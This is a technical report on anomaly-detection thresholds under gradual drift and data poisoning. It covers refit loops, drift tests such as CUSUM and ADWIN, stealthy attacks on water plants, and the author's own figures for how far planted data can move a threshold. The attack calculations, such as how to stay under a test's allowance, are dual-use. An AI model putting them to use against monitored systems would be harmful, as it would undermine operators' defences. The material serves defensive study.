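# Testing anomaly-detection thresholds against gradual drift and data poisoning

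## How an anomaly threshold is set and kept up to date

Anomaly detection finds unwanted events by looking for unusual ones. Security teams apply it to network traffic, system logs and login records, and engineers apply it to sensor networks and jet engine vibration. It is useful because it needs no examples of the events the operator hopes to catch. A detector fitted only to normal data can flag an attack that nobody has seen before, because the attack looks different from that data.

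An anomaly detector has three parts. The baseline is the data, or a model fitted to the data, that represents normal behaviour. The anomaly score measures how much a new observation differs from the baseline. The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

Han, Wang and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, divide neural-network detectors in security into two families. Some networks learn to compress and rebuild normal data. Their score is the rebuilding error, which grows when the input is unfamiliar, and an alarm follows when it exceeds the threshold. Others learn to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next line of a system log, and an alarm follows when the predicted probability of the line that arrives falls below the threshold. Reversing the probability scale makes the two equivalent, so from here on a high score means "unusual".

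### A worked example

If the scores of harmless events follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 3, about 0.135 per cent of harmless events will score above it. That share is the false alarm rate. On a network with a million harmless events a day, it amounts to about 1,350 false alarms a day.

Now suppose that harmful events follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 4. About 16 per cent of them score below 3 and raise no alarm, and this share is the miss rate. If ten harmful events occur in a day, the detector catches about eight, and the analysts have to find those eight among 1,350 false alarms. More than 99 per cent of alarms are false, even though the false alarm rate is tiny.

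Raising the threshold makes the detector looser, so it produces fewer false alarms but misses more anomalies. At 3.5, false alarms fall to about 230 a day and the miss rate rises to 31 per cent. Lowering the threshold makes the detector stricter, with the opposite effect. At 2, the miss rate is just over 2 per cent, but there are nearly 23,000 false alarms a day.

### Four ways to choose the number

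The simplest threshold is a fixed number. An operator watches the detector for a while, picks a value such as 3, and leaves it there. But if the baseline used to compute the score changes, the same event can score 3.2 one month and 2.7 the next, so it would be flagged the first time and not the second.

A second method sets the threshold at the mean of the baseline scores plus k standard deviations. With k = 3 and the numbers above, the threshold is again 3. This method adapts to the scale of the scores, but the figure of 0.135 per cent assumes that they are normally distributed. For other distributions, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 1/(1 + k²) of the scores lie at least that far above the mean, which is 10 per cent for k = 3. The operator finds the actual rate for a detector by counting its alarms.

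The operator can also set the threshold at a percentile of recent scores, such as the level that only one in a thousand of last month's scores exceeded. This method requires no assumption about the distribution of scores and makes the number of alarms roughly predictable, which suits a team with a fixed number of analysts. However, the threshold then depends on how common high scores are rather than how harmful the events are. If attacks become common enough to fill the top of last month's scores, the threshold rises above their scores.

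When each event has many measured features, the threshold can be a radius around a centre. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyses this design. Each event is a point x in a space with one dimension per feature. The baseline is the centre c, the average of the n training points, and the score is the distance ‖x − c‖. A score above the radius r raises an alarm, so the detector treats events inside a ball around c as normal. A kernel function lets the boundary take much more complicated shapes.

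### The update loop

None of these thresholds stays right for long if the world moves. Kloft and Laskov point out that network traffic changes with the time of day, and that the sequence of requests a computer's programs make to its operating system depends on which programs are running. Han and colleagues add new software patches, new devices and new protocols. They also note an asymmetry. A detector fitted only to normal data does not care how attackers change their habits, since it never had a model of attackers to begin with, but it suffers more than other systems when normal behaviour shifts. So operators refit, and a typical automatic refit goes like this:

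1. New events arrive, and the detector scores each one against the current baseline.
2. Events above the threshold raise an alarm, and the detector sets them aside.
3. All other events join the baseline. If the baseline is a rolling reference, meaning one built from the most recent data only, older events drop out to make room.
4. The software recomputes the mean, the spread or the centre, and from these the threshold.
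5. The next events meet the new threshold.

Nobody in this loop checks that the accepted events were harmless. Step 3 treats every event that scores below the threshold as harmless, but in the worked example 16 per cent of harmful events also score below it and become part of what the detector treats as normal.

Kloft and Laskov's model processes events one at a time and updates only when it accepts a point. The new point replaces an old one, which shifts the centre by 1/n of the difference between the two. The system may discard the oldest point, a random one, or the one nearest to the new point, or it may subtract a copy of the current average instead. Updates do not change the radius.

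When the threshold is a percentile, excluding flagged events from each refit gradually lowers it. Suppose each refit uses only the scores accepted since the last one and sets the threshold so that one in a thousand of them lies above it. The highest scores have already been removed, so each new threshold is slightly lower than the last. After twenty refits, the false alarm rate has grown from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent, even if the distribution of events stays the same. An operator can avoid this by computing the percentile over all scores, including flagged ones, but then the scores from an attacker's flagged events also affect the threshold.

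### Stale or steerable

An operator who distrusts the update loop can switch it off and keep a fixed baseline from a period that people have checked, but the threshold then no longer adjusts to drift. In the same example, if harmless scores drift upward by one standard deviation while the threshold stays at 3, false alarms rise from 1,350 a day to nearly 23,000. If all scores, including harmful ones, drift downward by the same amount, false alarms fall to about 30 a day, but the miss rate rises from 16 to 50 per cent. This second failure is probably worse, and it is harder to notice because the drop in false alarms looks like an improvement.

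When the threshold is refitted automatically on accepted events, anyone who supplies data can influence it. Suppose the threshold is the mean plus three standard deviations, and an attacker supplies one in ten accepted events, each with a score of 2.9. None of these events raises an alarm, but after a single refit the mean rises to about 0.3, the standard deviation increases, and the threshold rises to about 4.1. More than half of the harmful events now pass. A more patient attacker can take smaller steps over many refits. This slow poisoning is known in the literature as a boiling frog attack.

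In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues pointed out that continuous learning copes with long-term change but also gives an adversary the chance to shape that change. They warned that a gradual attack of this kind may be hard to detect. The attacker does not need to break into anything, because sending traffic is enough to influence the training data. Kloft and Laskov compare this to file permissions, where the attacker cannot "write" to the training data but can "append" to it. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the fitted model, because anyone able to listen to the same traffic can fit nearly the same one.

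Retraining on a schedule does not solve the problem. Han and colleagues object that people have to label the data and nobody knows how often to retrain. A late update leaves the system open to new threats or overwhelms its operators with false alarms.

It is harder to say how often attackers exploit the loop in practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as AI 100-2, describes poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training, but lists three documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. And someone submitted many near-identical variants of one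 ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify the family. In each case the attackers relied on the system updating itself after release. The cases are evidence that attackers target update loops, but they provide little evidence of how far a threshold would move, because none of the three systems is an anomaly detector with a threshold.

### Drift, evasion and poisoning

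Harmful events can fall below the threshold for three reasons, which call for different responses. Drift is change in the data over time that isn't meant to mislead the detector. The other two are attacks: evasion, in which an attacker disguises an individual input without changing the baseline, and poisoning, in which an attacker plants data to shift the baseline or the threshold in their favor.

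*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a good example of evasion from work by Tan and colleagues in 2002. The targeted detector examined short runs of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and flagged any run absent from normal use. The researchers rewrote two known exploits so that the shortest unfamiliar run was longer than the detector's window. This made every window look ordinary without changing the baseline.

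In one example of poisoning, a spammer targets a spam filter that counts single words. Before the campaign starts, the spammer rearranges the words of the planned advertisement into an innocent-sounding message and sends it. The filter retrains on that message and learns to associate those words with legitimate mail. The attack fails if the campaign begins before the filter retrains.

Barreno and colleagues (2010) sort attacks into eight classes along three axes. The first is whether the attack influences the training data (causative) or exploits existing weaknesses (exploratory). The second is whether it makes the detector miss harmful input (integrity) or denies service, usually through false alarms (availability). The third is whether it is aimed at one particular input (targeted) or a broad class of inputs (indiscriminate). The first two axes matter most for a threshold.

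| What happens | Does the baseline move? | Resulting error | Term in Barreno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Only if someone refits it | Misses or false alarms | None, as there is no attacker |
| Evasion | No | Misses | Exploratory integrity |
| Poisoning to cause misses | Yes | Misses | Causative integrity |
| Poisoning to cause false alarms | Yes | False alarms | Causative availability |
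| Flooding with junk input | No | False alarms | Exploratory availability |

The NIST taxonomy uses the plainer terms "poisoning" for attacks during training and "evasion" for disguised inputs after deployment. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It adds stealing private information to the goals of compromising integrity and availability.

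The two schemes define the same terms differently, so it is safer to say whether an attack causes misses or false alarms than to name its category. For Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all inputs, and integrity poisoning makes it fail on a small chosen set. They therefore classify the poisoning of centroid detectors as an availability attack, whereas Kloft and Laskov call their own attack on such a detector a causative integrity attack, because it produces misses. Even the 2006 and 2010 papers differ, since the 2006 paper counts both kinds of error towards availability. Kloft and Laskov also use "red herring" for junk that sets off false alarms, while the 2010 paper uses it for a training attack that causes misses.

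The mismatch matters in practice because advice is tied to the labels. Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning is usually detectable through standard performance metrics such as precision and recall. Calculating those metrics requires events known to be harmful. An operator who has only the daily count of alarms will not notice poisoning that causes misses, because that count stays flat or falls.

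### False alarms as a route to a looser threshold

Poisoning that causes false alarms can lead the administrator to switch the detector off, as Barreno and colleagues pointed out in their 2006 paper. One example of such poisoning in the 2010 paper is the "allergy attack" that Chung and Mok devised against Autograph, a system that wrote its own rules for blocking computer worms. The attacking machine first scanned the network, so that Autograph classified it as infected, and then sent traffic resembling legitimate requests. Autograph then generated rules that blocked the legitimate requests. Kloft and Laskov observe that junk input can also lead the administrator to switch the detector off, even without poisoning.

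Raising the threshold is a milder response than switching the detector off. Kloft and Laskov note in a footnote that operators usually set the radius by hand and retune it after inspecting alarms, including false ones. They give this as a reason not to update the radius automatically, which would let an attacker poison it directly. But manual tuning is also an update loop, with a tired analyst adjusting the radius instead of a formula. In the worked example, a team that can handle 250 alarms a day has good reason to raise the threshold from 3 to 3.5, which nearly doubles the miss rate.

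There is decent evidence that analysts tire of false alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alarms, and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and 2 disagreed, while 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming and 4 did not. Asked whether their tools frequently miss real events, 5 agreed, 6 disagreed and 9 were neutral. This last result is perhaps the most telling, because analysts hear about false alarms all day but rarely about misses, so the only pressure on their tuning is to reduce false alarms.

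They also recount the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had disabled the function that would have deleted the malicious file automatically, a common choice when people do not trust the alarms.

The samples are small, and the researchers claim no statistical significance for the survey. They cite earlier work by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Their own interviews trace most of the supposed false positives to "benign triggers", which are correct alarms with a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation keeps on purpose. Many of the alarms also come from hand-written rules rather than anomaly scores. So the studies support the claim that floods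 of alarms wear people down, but it is only a plausible inference from how these teams work that an attacker could create such a flood deliberately and then stay below the threshold the operators have raised.

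## Slow change and the tests meant to notice it

A fixed threshold can become wrong when the data changes. Whether anyone notices depends on the pattern of the change as well as its size. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), a simulation study of when to refit models on streaming data, uses three standard patterns of drift. Abrupt drift is a jump at a single moment, such as when a fraud technique changes overnight. Gradual drift is a slow shift from an old state to a new one, which takes 1,000 steps in the study's simulations. Recurring drift alternates between two states, such as weekdays and weekends.

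### What each pattern does to a fixed threshold

In the earlier worked example, which has 1,350 false alarms a day, a sudden rise of one standard deviation in the harmless scores would be obvious. If the same rise takes 1,000 days, the first day adds about four false alarms, while chance moves the daily count by about 37 in either direction. After 100 days the count is near 1,870, though each day's count still looks like the previous day's.

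If all scores, including those for harmful cases, instead fall by 0.001 standard deviations a day, the miss rate rises from 16 per cent to 18 per cent after 100 days and 26 per cent after a year. Over that year, false alarms drop below 400 a day.

Recurring drift produces errors at predictable times. If all scores drop by one standard deviation every night and recover every morning, half of the harmful events at night go undetected, and an attacker who knows this can wait until then to attack.

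Counting alarms is therefore a poor way to notice slow change. The usual alternative is a change detector, a statistical test that monitors a stream of numbers, such as anomaly scores or error rates, and signals when their distribution has changed.

### Comparing two windows

The most direct test compares an older window of data with a recent one. For a change in the mean, it has four steps:

1. Average the scores in each window.
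2. Subtract the older average from the newer one.
3. Divide the difference by its standard error, which is the amount it typically varies by chance. The result is the z-value.
4. Signal a change if z is above some limit, such as 3, or below its negative.

Other versions compare more than the mean. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

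Whether a test that compares two windows notices slow drift depends a lot on where the older window sits. In a hypothetical example, the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises by 0.001 per step. Two adjacent sliding windows of 200 points are centred 200 steps apart, so their means differ by 0.2 on average. The standard error of that difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, which gives an average z of 2. After 5,000 steps the mean has risen by 5 standard deviations, but the average z is still 2 because both windows have moved with the drift.

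With a fixed reference, here the 200 points from before the rise began, the average z grows by 1 for every 100 steps of drift and reaches 5 when the mean has moved by only half a standard deviation. A fixed reference can therefore also serve as a defence, but the test signals just as readily when the change is harmless.

Noise makes the rolling test look somewhat better than this. If it runs every 400 steps on fresh data with a limit of 3, each run has about a 16 per cent chance of signalling, and the chance of at least one signal in 5,000 steps is about 87 per cent. But the measured difference would be only a little over 0.3 standard deviations when the true displacement may be 3 or 4, and an operator could reasonably dismiss it. A drift ten times slower is much harder to detect. The test then signals on about 0.32 per cent of runs, compared with 0.27 per cent when there is no drift, yet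 after 50,000 steps the mean has still moved by 5 standard deviations.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, identified which changes a two-window test misses even with unlimited data. Two adjacent sliding windows miss exactly those changes that repeat with a period equal to the window length. A fixed reference misses them only if their average also equals that of the reference period. Neither setup would miss a steady slope given unlimited data, so the problem in the example is that each comparison provides little evidence, and larger windows would help. Detectors that update in chunks can also miss any change that begins and ends within a chunk.

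Their experiments mostly support this. On periodic streams of 1,000 points, designed to evade a test that compares adjacent windows of 100 points, the smallest p-value stayed above 0.27 in nine runs out of ten, so the test detected no change in those runs. Tests with a fixed reference of 150 points, or a reference that kept growing, gave p-values near zero on the same streams. Running several tests with different windows therefore helps, because a change has to evade all of them to go undetected.

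Hinder and colleagues also used this weakness to find leaks. Water consumption follows daily and weekly cycles, which make leaks harder to find. One-day windows flagged the weekends, but one-week windows cancelled out the weekly cycle and mainly flagged the leak.

### Which numbers to compare

A test on raw inputs can flag changes that don't affect the detector's performance. In a public card-fraud dataset that Dasari examined, 190 of 428 features shifted significantly between the first half and the second. The model's performance did not consistently decline, so Dasari excluded the dataset from the study.

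Han and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the detector's outputs. Their 2023 framework, OWAD, looks for shifts in normal behaviour, and its procedure is as follows:

1. Collect an old sample that resembles the training data, and a new sample.
2. Rescale the detector's outputs. Raw outputs tend to bunch together, for instance between 0.9 and 1.0, which hides differences between the samples.
3. Run a hypothesis test on the two sets of rescaled outputs.
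4. If they differ, search for a small group of new samples that accounts for most of the difference, and have people label that group.
5. Remove any anomalies and update the model, while restricting changes to the parameters that matter most for the old behaviour that is still valid.

Step 4 is necessary because the hypothesis test cannot distinguish new normal behaviour from a real attack. Both look unfamiliar to a model trained only on normal data. After an update, the old samples that still apply and the newly labelled ones form the reference for the next round, so the reference changes only through samples that somebody has checked. Han and colleagues tested the system on logs from an electric power control system and on research datasets, and reported better adaptation with fewer labels than earlier methods needed.

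Later systems differ in whether they test for shift at all. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares its own method with OWAD and with SSF, which keeps a memory of representative samples and updates the model whether or not a shift has occurred. Updating regardless means the operator doesn't have to rely on a weak test, but it also removes the only point at which the system would have prompted a person to look.

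### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of deviations, so that many small ones can add up to an alarm. After each observation it computes

S = max(0, S + x − k)

and signals when S reaches h. Here x is how far the observation lies above its expected value. The allowance k is subtracted at every step so that ordinary variation does not build up, and the maximum stops S from going below zero and storing credit against future deviations.

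In a stream without noise, with k = 0.5 and h = 5 (again invented figures), a constant deviation of 1 adds 0.5 to S per step and raises the alarm at step 10. A deviation of 0.6 takes 50 steps. A deviation of 0.5 or less adds nothing, so it never raises the alarm, however long it lasts. If x measures how far each reading departs from a prediction based on the previous reading, the departures accumulate. After 1,000 steps with a deviation of 0.5, the reading is 500 units from where it should be and S is still zero.

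The attack can also be intermittent. A deviation of 2 for three steps raises S to 4.5, and nine quiet steps bring it back to zero. The average deviation is still 0.5 per step. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes on-and-off attacks of this kind and notes that CUSUM assumes a persistent change. It adds that a strict limit on false alarms forces the operator to set a high h, which lets the attacker push S higher without triggering an alarm.

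The noise in real streams makes a bias harder to hide. With random variation of standard deviation 1 and no attack, the same CUSUM gives a false alarm roughly every 900 steps. A constant bias of 0.25 cuts the average time to an alarm to about 140 steps, and a bias of 0.5 cuts it to about 38. So the noiseless case mainly applies to an attacker who writes the readings directly and can leave the noise out.

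The Page–Hinkley test is related to CUSUM and usually uses the stream's running average as the expected value. In the stream that rises by 0.001 per step, the average of all data since the start falls further behind the current value, and the excess builds up until the test signals. But if the average gives more weight to recent data and trails by a steady 200 steps, the excess stays at 0.2, and an allowance larger than that can hide the drift indefinitely. Choosing the average is therefore a less obvious version of the choice between a fixed and a rolling reference.

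A drift test can also miss a change because of its direction. *LE3D* (2022), a system for small devices, describes the Page–Hinkley test as responding by default only to a rising mean. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version in River, a Python library for streaming data, checks both directions by default. An operator worried about missed anomalies needs a test that also responds to falling scores.

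### ADWIN

The right length for a test window depends on the rate of change, which nobody knows in advance. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN, which adjusts the length automatically. It keeps one window of recent data and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a bound that depends on their sizes and the chosen confidence, ADWIN signals a change and discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved limits on ADWIN's rates of false positives and false negatives.

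People disagree about how well ADWIN copes with gradual drift. *FLAME* (2024), a system for models trained across many devices, calls it effective because its window can grow long enough to contain a long-term change. Dasari calls it blind to gradual drift. Different set-ups probably explain much of the disagreement, since Dasari set ADWIN's window size to 500 on synthetic data in which the drift took 1,000 steps. When the model stayed frozen between refits, refitting on a schedule gave accuracy roughly 9 to 16 percentage points higher than refitting on ADWIN's signals or on a simple error limit, under abrupt and gradual drift.

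*Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that if the mean drifts by b per step, ADWIN's window tends to grow to a length on the order of b^(−2/3), and the mean moves by only about b^(1/3) inside it. For b = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 100 steps and a movement of 0.1. This helps someone who wants an up-to-date average, but it is less helpful for guarding a threshold, because each signal concerns a small movement and the discarded data showed where the stream began. An operator who wants to know the total displacement has to record it separately.

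Benchmarks suggest caution about both tests. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) includes data streams in which new clusters or branches appear, or clusters merge. ADWIN detected between 15 and 25 per cent of these changes and Page–Hinkley between 63 and 71 per cent, with typical delays of 2,000 to 3,400 steps. For each test, only about one signal in twenty was correct.

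### When the model adapts before the test can signal

Many systems use a change detector to monitor a model that is itself learning. Minato and colleagues show how the two can interfere with each other. They used an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that learns from every example and replaces outdated trees, and monitored its errors with a separate CUSUM detector. The researchers then abruptly changed the correct answers, which made the forest's error rate jump.

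With h = 50 and a jump of 0.33 in the error rate, the CUSUM would need about 156 steps of sustained errors to signal, but the forest recovered before then. The CUSUM detected none of 100 changes, and only 49 even when the researchers stopped the forest from replacing trees. Ordinary learning in the existing trees had removed almost 99 per cent of the excess errors.

Larger changes could be harder to catch than moderate ones because the forest adapted to them faster. With h = 25, the monitor missed 8 per cent of jumps of about 0.33 and 96 per cent of jumps of 0.50. With h = 8, it caught most changes above 0.15, but false alarms became too frequent to be practical once the stream contained some baseline noise. ADWIN did better as the outside monitor when it ran its test at every step, missing under 5 per cent of strong changes. At River's default of one test every 32 steps, it missed more than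 half of the strongest changes.

These experiments concern classifiers that receive the correct label right after each prediction, which anomaly detectors seldom do. Still, a detector with a rolling reference has a similar structure. Each refit pulls recent scores back towards normal, so a change detector monitoring those scores loses evidence of the change as the baseline moves. Computing the scores against a frozen copy of the baseline would avoid this.

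### Measuring a detector by the damage it lets through

A test never detects an attacker who always stays just below its alarm threshold, so the usual comparison of hits and false alarms is no use to the operator. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) instead measured damage by how far an undetected attacker can push a physical quantity, such as a water level, per unit of time. They plotted this against the average time between false alarms.

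The attacker knows the plant model, the test and its alarm level. The detector predicts the next sensor reading and checks how far the reported reading differs from it. If the test has no memory and alarms on any single difference above a limit, the attacker can shift the reading by the full limit at every step. But if the test is CUSUM, the attacker can raise its running sum to the alarm level once, and after that can shift the reading by only k per step.

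In an experiment at a room-sized water treatment plant, the attacker reported a tank level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller shut the inlet at a reported 0.8 metres and the tank overflowed at 1.1, so the attacker had to hide a 0.3-metre difference to cause a spill. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the memoryless test allowed a spill unless its limit was low enough to cause many false alarms. A CUSUM test with about one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented the spill.

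The acidity of the water was harder to protect. Water below pH 5 damages the plant's filters and pipes. The attacker needed more than five minutes to bring the pH that low against the most detailed of three models of the process, and less than three minutes against the other two. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against all three.

CUSUM also outperformed tests without memory on traffic from a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers, and in simulations of a power grid. The exception was at alarm levels so low that false alarms came every few seconds. The result was awkward for the field because most of the earlier studies in the survey by Urbina and colleagues had used tests without memory. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can defeat both kinds of test by making the reports match the predictions perfectly.

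Control engineers adopted the measure. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compares CUSUM with a memoryless chi-squared test by false alarms and by the loss of performance that attacks can cause. Murguia, Shames and colleagues (2018), in *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems*, gave methods for redesigning the controller and monitor together to minimise the effect of a hidden attack while keeping the performance the plant needs. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) separates attacks that raise no alarms from "hidden" attacks. The distinction matters because an attacker can raise a few alarms and still go unnoticed if they come no more often than the false ones.

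Recent papers still use this idea. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (2025) studies when injected errors that grow without limit can stay hidden, and it defines an attacker's success as the harm done while undetected. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) measures an attack's stealth by the statistical evidence it leaves in the data.

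Other recent work measures detection on recorded attacks. *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset of power-grid traffic, recommends reporting the number of attacks detected and of false alarms, and the average time to detection. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that its detector caught one slow attack on a water plant after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88.0 and 112.5 seconds for two neural-network detectors. Operators need figures like these, but a recorded attack stays the same when they change the threshold. An attacker facing the faster detector might have chosen a smaller bias.

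### Gradual drift in simulated robots

In the preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested how slow a drift has to be to escape an anomaly detector. Hong used four simulated robots that had learned to move (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) and trained a neural network for each one to predict its next sensor readings from its current readings and action. The anomaly score was the squared prediction error.

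An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were clean, and Hong then added a growing error to the velocity readings. After t further steps the error was εt, where ε is the drift rate. Hong tried 16 values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes for each combination of settings, and used three families of detector:

- The first smooths the score and alarms when it stays several standard deviations above its clean level for a set number of steps.
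- The second alarms when the score's variance over 50 steps rises well above its clean level.
- The third compares the score with the 95th or 99th percentile of its clean values and does no smoothing.

For every robot and every family, detection rose steeply from near 0 to near 100 per cent as ε increased, but the value of ε at which it rose varied a good deal. The table gives the range of these values for the first family across its settings. The last column gives the calculated size of the error after 700 steps.

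| Robot | Average squared error on clean data | Drift rate at which detection sets in | Error after 700 steps at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.21 to 2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 | 4.9 to 8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.21 to 2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |

A model that predicts well does not necessarily make a sensitive detector. Hopper had by far the smallest prediction error but needed the fastest drift to trigger detection. For each robot separately, a simple formula based on the detector's settings predicted the critical rate well for three of the four (R² of 0.89 to 0.97) and less well for Walker2d (0.78). Some Walker2d detectors raised false alarms in up to 44 per cent of episodes. A single formula for all four robots predicted the critical rate poorly (R² of 0.45).

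Network size made no real difference. Hong compared hidden layers of 128, 512 and 1,024 units. In HalfCheetah, the average error on clean data fell from 0.254 to 0.145, but the critical drift rate hardly changed. The first family of detectors divides by the normal variation of the score, which is also smaller when the network's errors are smaller.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell over before any alarm. At ε = 0.05 it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector fired. Hopper's own fragility explains some of these falls, since it fell in about half of episodes even with almost no drift. But the detectors needed about 50 steps of data, which is too slow to prevent a failure that takes 25. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness" and concludes that such a robot needs monitoring from outside.

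I would be careful with the phrase "drift rate" here, though.

The detectors compared every score with a fixed reference of 300 clean steps, and the added error grew throughout. In a longer episode, a slower drift could reach the same size, so the critical rate would probably fall, though it might not with a rolling reference.

Hong also dismisses CUSUM and Page–Hinkley as fundamentally unsuited to this kind of score, but the evidence does not establish this. CUSUM raised false alarms more than 95 per cent of the time without any drift, but Hong does not report the k and h used, and a high false alarm rate at one setting does not rule out the method. Urbina and colleagues chose k so that the total stayed near zero on clean data. Tuning CUSUM is harder for Hong's score because the prediction errors wander even without drift.

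### Is oscillating drift invisible?

Hong's boldest claim is that monitors which rely on prediction error cannot detect drift that oscillates around zero, and that attackers could exploit this. The claim rests on tests of a second kind of drift, in which the added error swings between +ε and −ε every 100 steps. No detector caught it in any robot, even at ε = 0.5.

Comparing the oscillation with steady drift at the same ε is unfair, because the steady error grows to 700 times the oscillation's largest value. Hong reports that in HalfCheetah at ε = 0.01, steady drift raised the power of the score signal to about 200 times its clean level, while the oscillation left it at 0.8 times. But by the end of the episode the steady error had reached 7, while the oscillating error never exceeded 0.01. Even a steady rate of 0.001 ends at 0.7, more than the largest oscillation Hong tried.

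Oscillation may well be harder to detect than steady drift of the same size, at least for these detectors. In Ant, some detected steady drift that ended at an error of about 0.07, but none detected an oscillation of height 0.5.

However, Hong's explanation is doubtful. It says that positive and negative errors cancel over each cycle, but the score squares each error, so they cannot cancel. More likely, the network receives the distorted readings as input and predicts similarly distorted ones, so the score mostly reflects how much the added error changes from one step to the next. For an oscillation of height 0.5, that change is at most about 0.03, and its square is about 0.001, which is below the clean error of all four robots. Hong did not test this second explanation. If it is right, a faster oscillation of the same height would be easier to detect.

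The results of Hinder and colleagues also count against a general rule. In their analysis, a sliding two-window test misses an oscillation only when the oscillation's period fits the window, and a window of a different length detects it. A proper test of Hong's claim would give both kinds of drift the same peak error and vary the period.

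## How far planted data can move a threshold

How far planted data can move a threshold depends mostly on the formula used to set it. An attacker who supplies 1 per cent of the data can fully control a threshold that flags the top 1 per cent of scores, but can move the centre of a centroid detector by only a hundredth of the detector's radius.

The calculations below for percentile thresholds and for the mean plus k standard deviations are this report's own, not published results. They use the earlier example, with harmless scores centred on 0 and harmful scores on 4. Throughout, v is the attacker's share. Kloft and Laskov proved the limits for a radius around a moving centre.

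### A percentile of recent scores

Suppose an operator wants to flag the top share a of scores and computes the threshold over all recent scores, including those of flagged events. An attacker plants very high scores, which make up a share v of the window. The effect on harmless events follows in three steps:

1. The refit places a share a of the whole window above the threshold.
2. The planted scores take up v of that, which leaves a − v for harmless events.
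3. Harmless events make up only 1 − v of the window, so the share of them above the threshold falls to (a − v)/(1 − v).

With a quota a of 1 per cent and a planted share v of 0.5 per cent, the detector flags about 0.5 per cent of harmless events instead of 1 per cent. The threshold rises from 2.33 to 2.57, and the miss rate rises from 4.7 to 7.7 per cent. This is a modest gain for the attacker, but the threshold rises faster as v approaches a. At a planted share of 0.9 per cent, the threshold is 3.09 and the miss rate is 18 per cent. At 0.99 per cent, the threshold is 3.72 and the miss rate is 39 per cent. Once v reaches a, planted scores fill the whole quota, and the attacker can set the threshold by choosing those scores.

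An attacker needs to plant less data when the operator sets the threshold to raise fewer alarms. If the threshold flags one score in a thousand, an attacker can control it by planting 0.1 per cent of the events, or 1,000 a day on a network that records a million.

At first, every planted event raises an alarm. On the same network, with a = 1 per cent and v = 0.5 per cent, the daily count jumps from 10,000 alarms to nearly 15,000. After the refit, the count returns to 10,000 because the formula fixes it at that number, but half of those alarms now come from planted events. Someone who watches only the count would see a rise that ended on its own.

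Leaving flagged events out of the refit stops an attacker from raising the threshold this way, because no accepted score lies above the threshold and so no percentile of the accepted scores can either. However, the threshold then sinks with each refit, as described in the earlier section, and it sinks faster when the operator flags more. The 99th percentile of the accepted scores is the 98.01th percentile of the original scores, so one refit raises the false alarm rate from 1 to 1.99 per cent, and ten refits raise it to 10.5 per cent. An attacker can stop the threshold from sinking by planting events that score just under it. If such events make up 1 per cent of those accepted, the next refit leaves the threshold almost unchanged.

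### The mean plus a number of standard deviations

By contrast, an attacker can raise a threshold set at the mean plus k standard deviations by planting events that the detector accepts, as in the earlier example with planted scores of 2.9. The attacker can raise it most by planting each new batch with scores just under the current threshold.

To find where this ends, call the current threshold T and suppose that a share v of the accepted scores sits at T. The rest have mean 0 and variance 1. The mixture then has mean vT and variance (1 − v)(1 + vT²), so the refit gives a new threshold of

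vT + k√((1 − v)(1 + vT²)).

The threshold stops moving when this equals T. Setting the two equal and solving gives

T² = k²/(1 − (1 + k²)v).

For k = 3 the formula becomes T² = 9/(1 − 10v), with the following results.

| Attacker's share | Where the threshold settles | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 16% |
| 1% | 3.16 | 20% |
| 2% | 3.35 | 26% |
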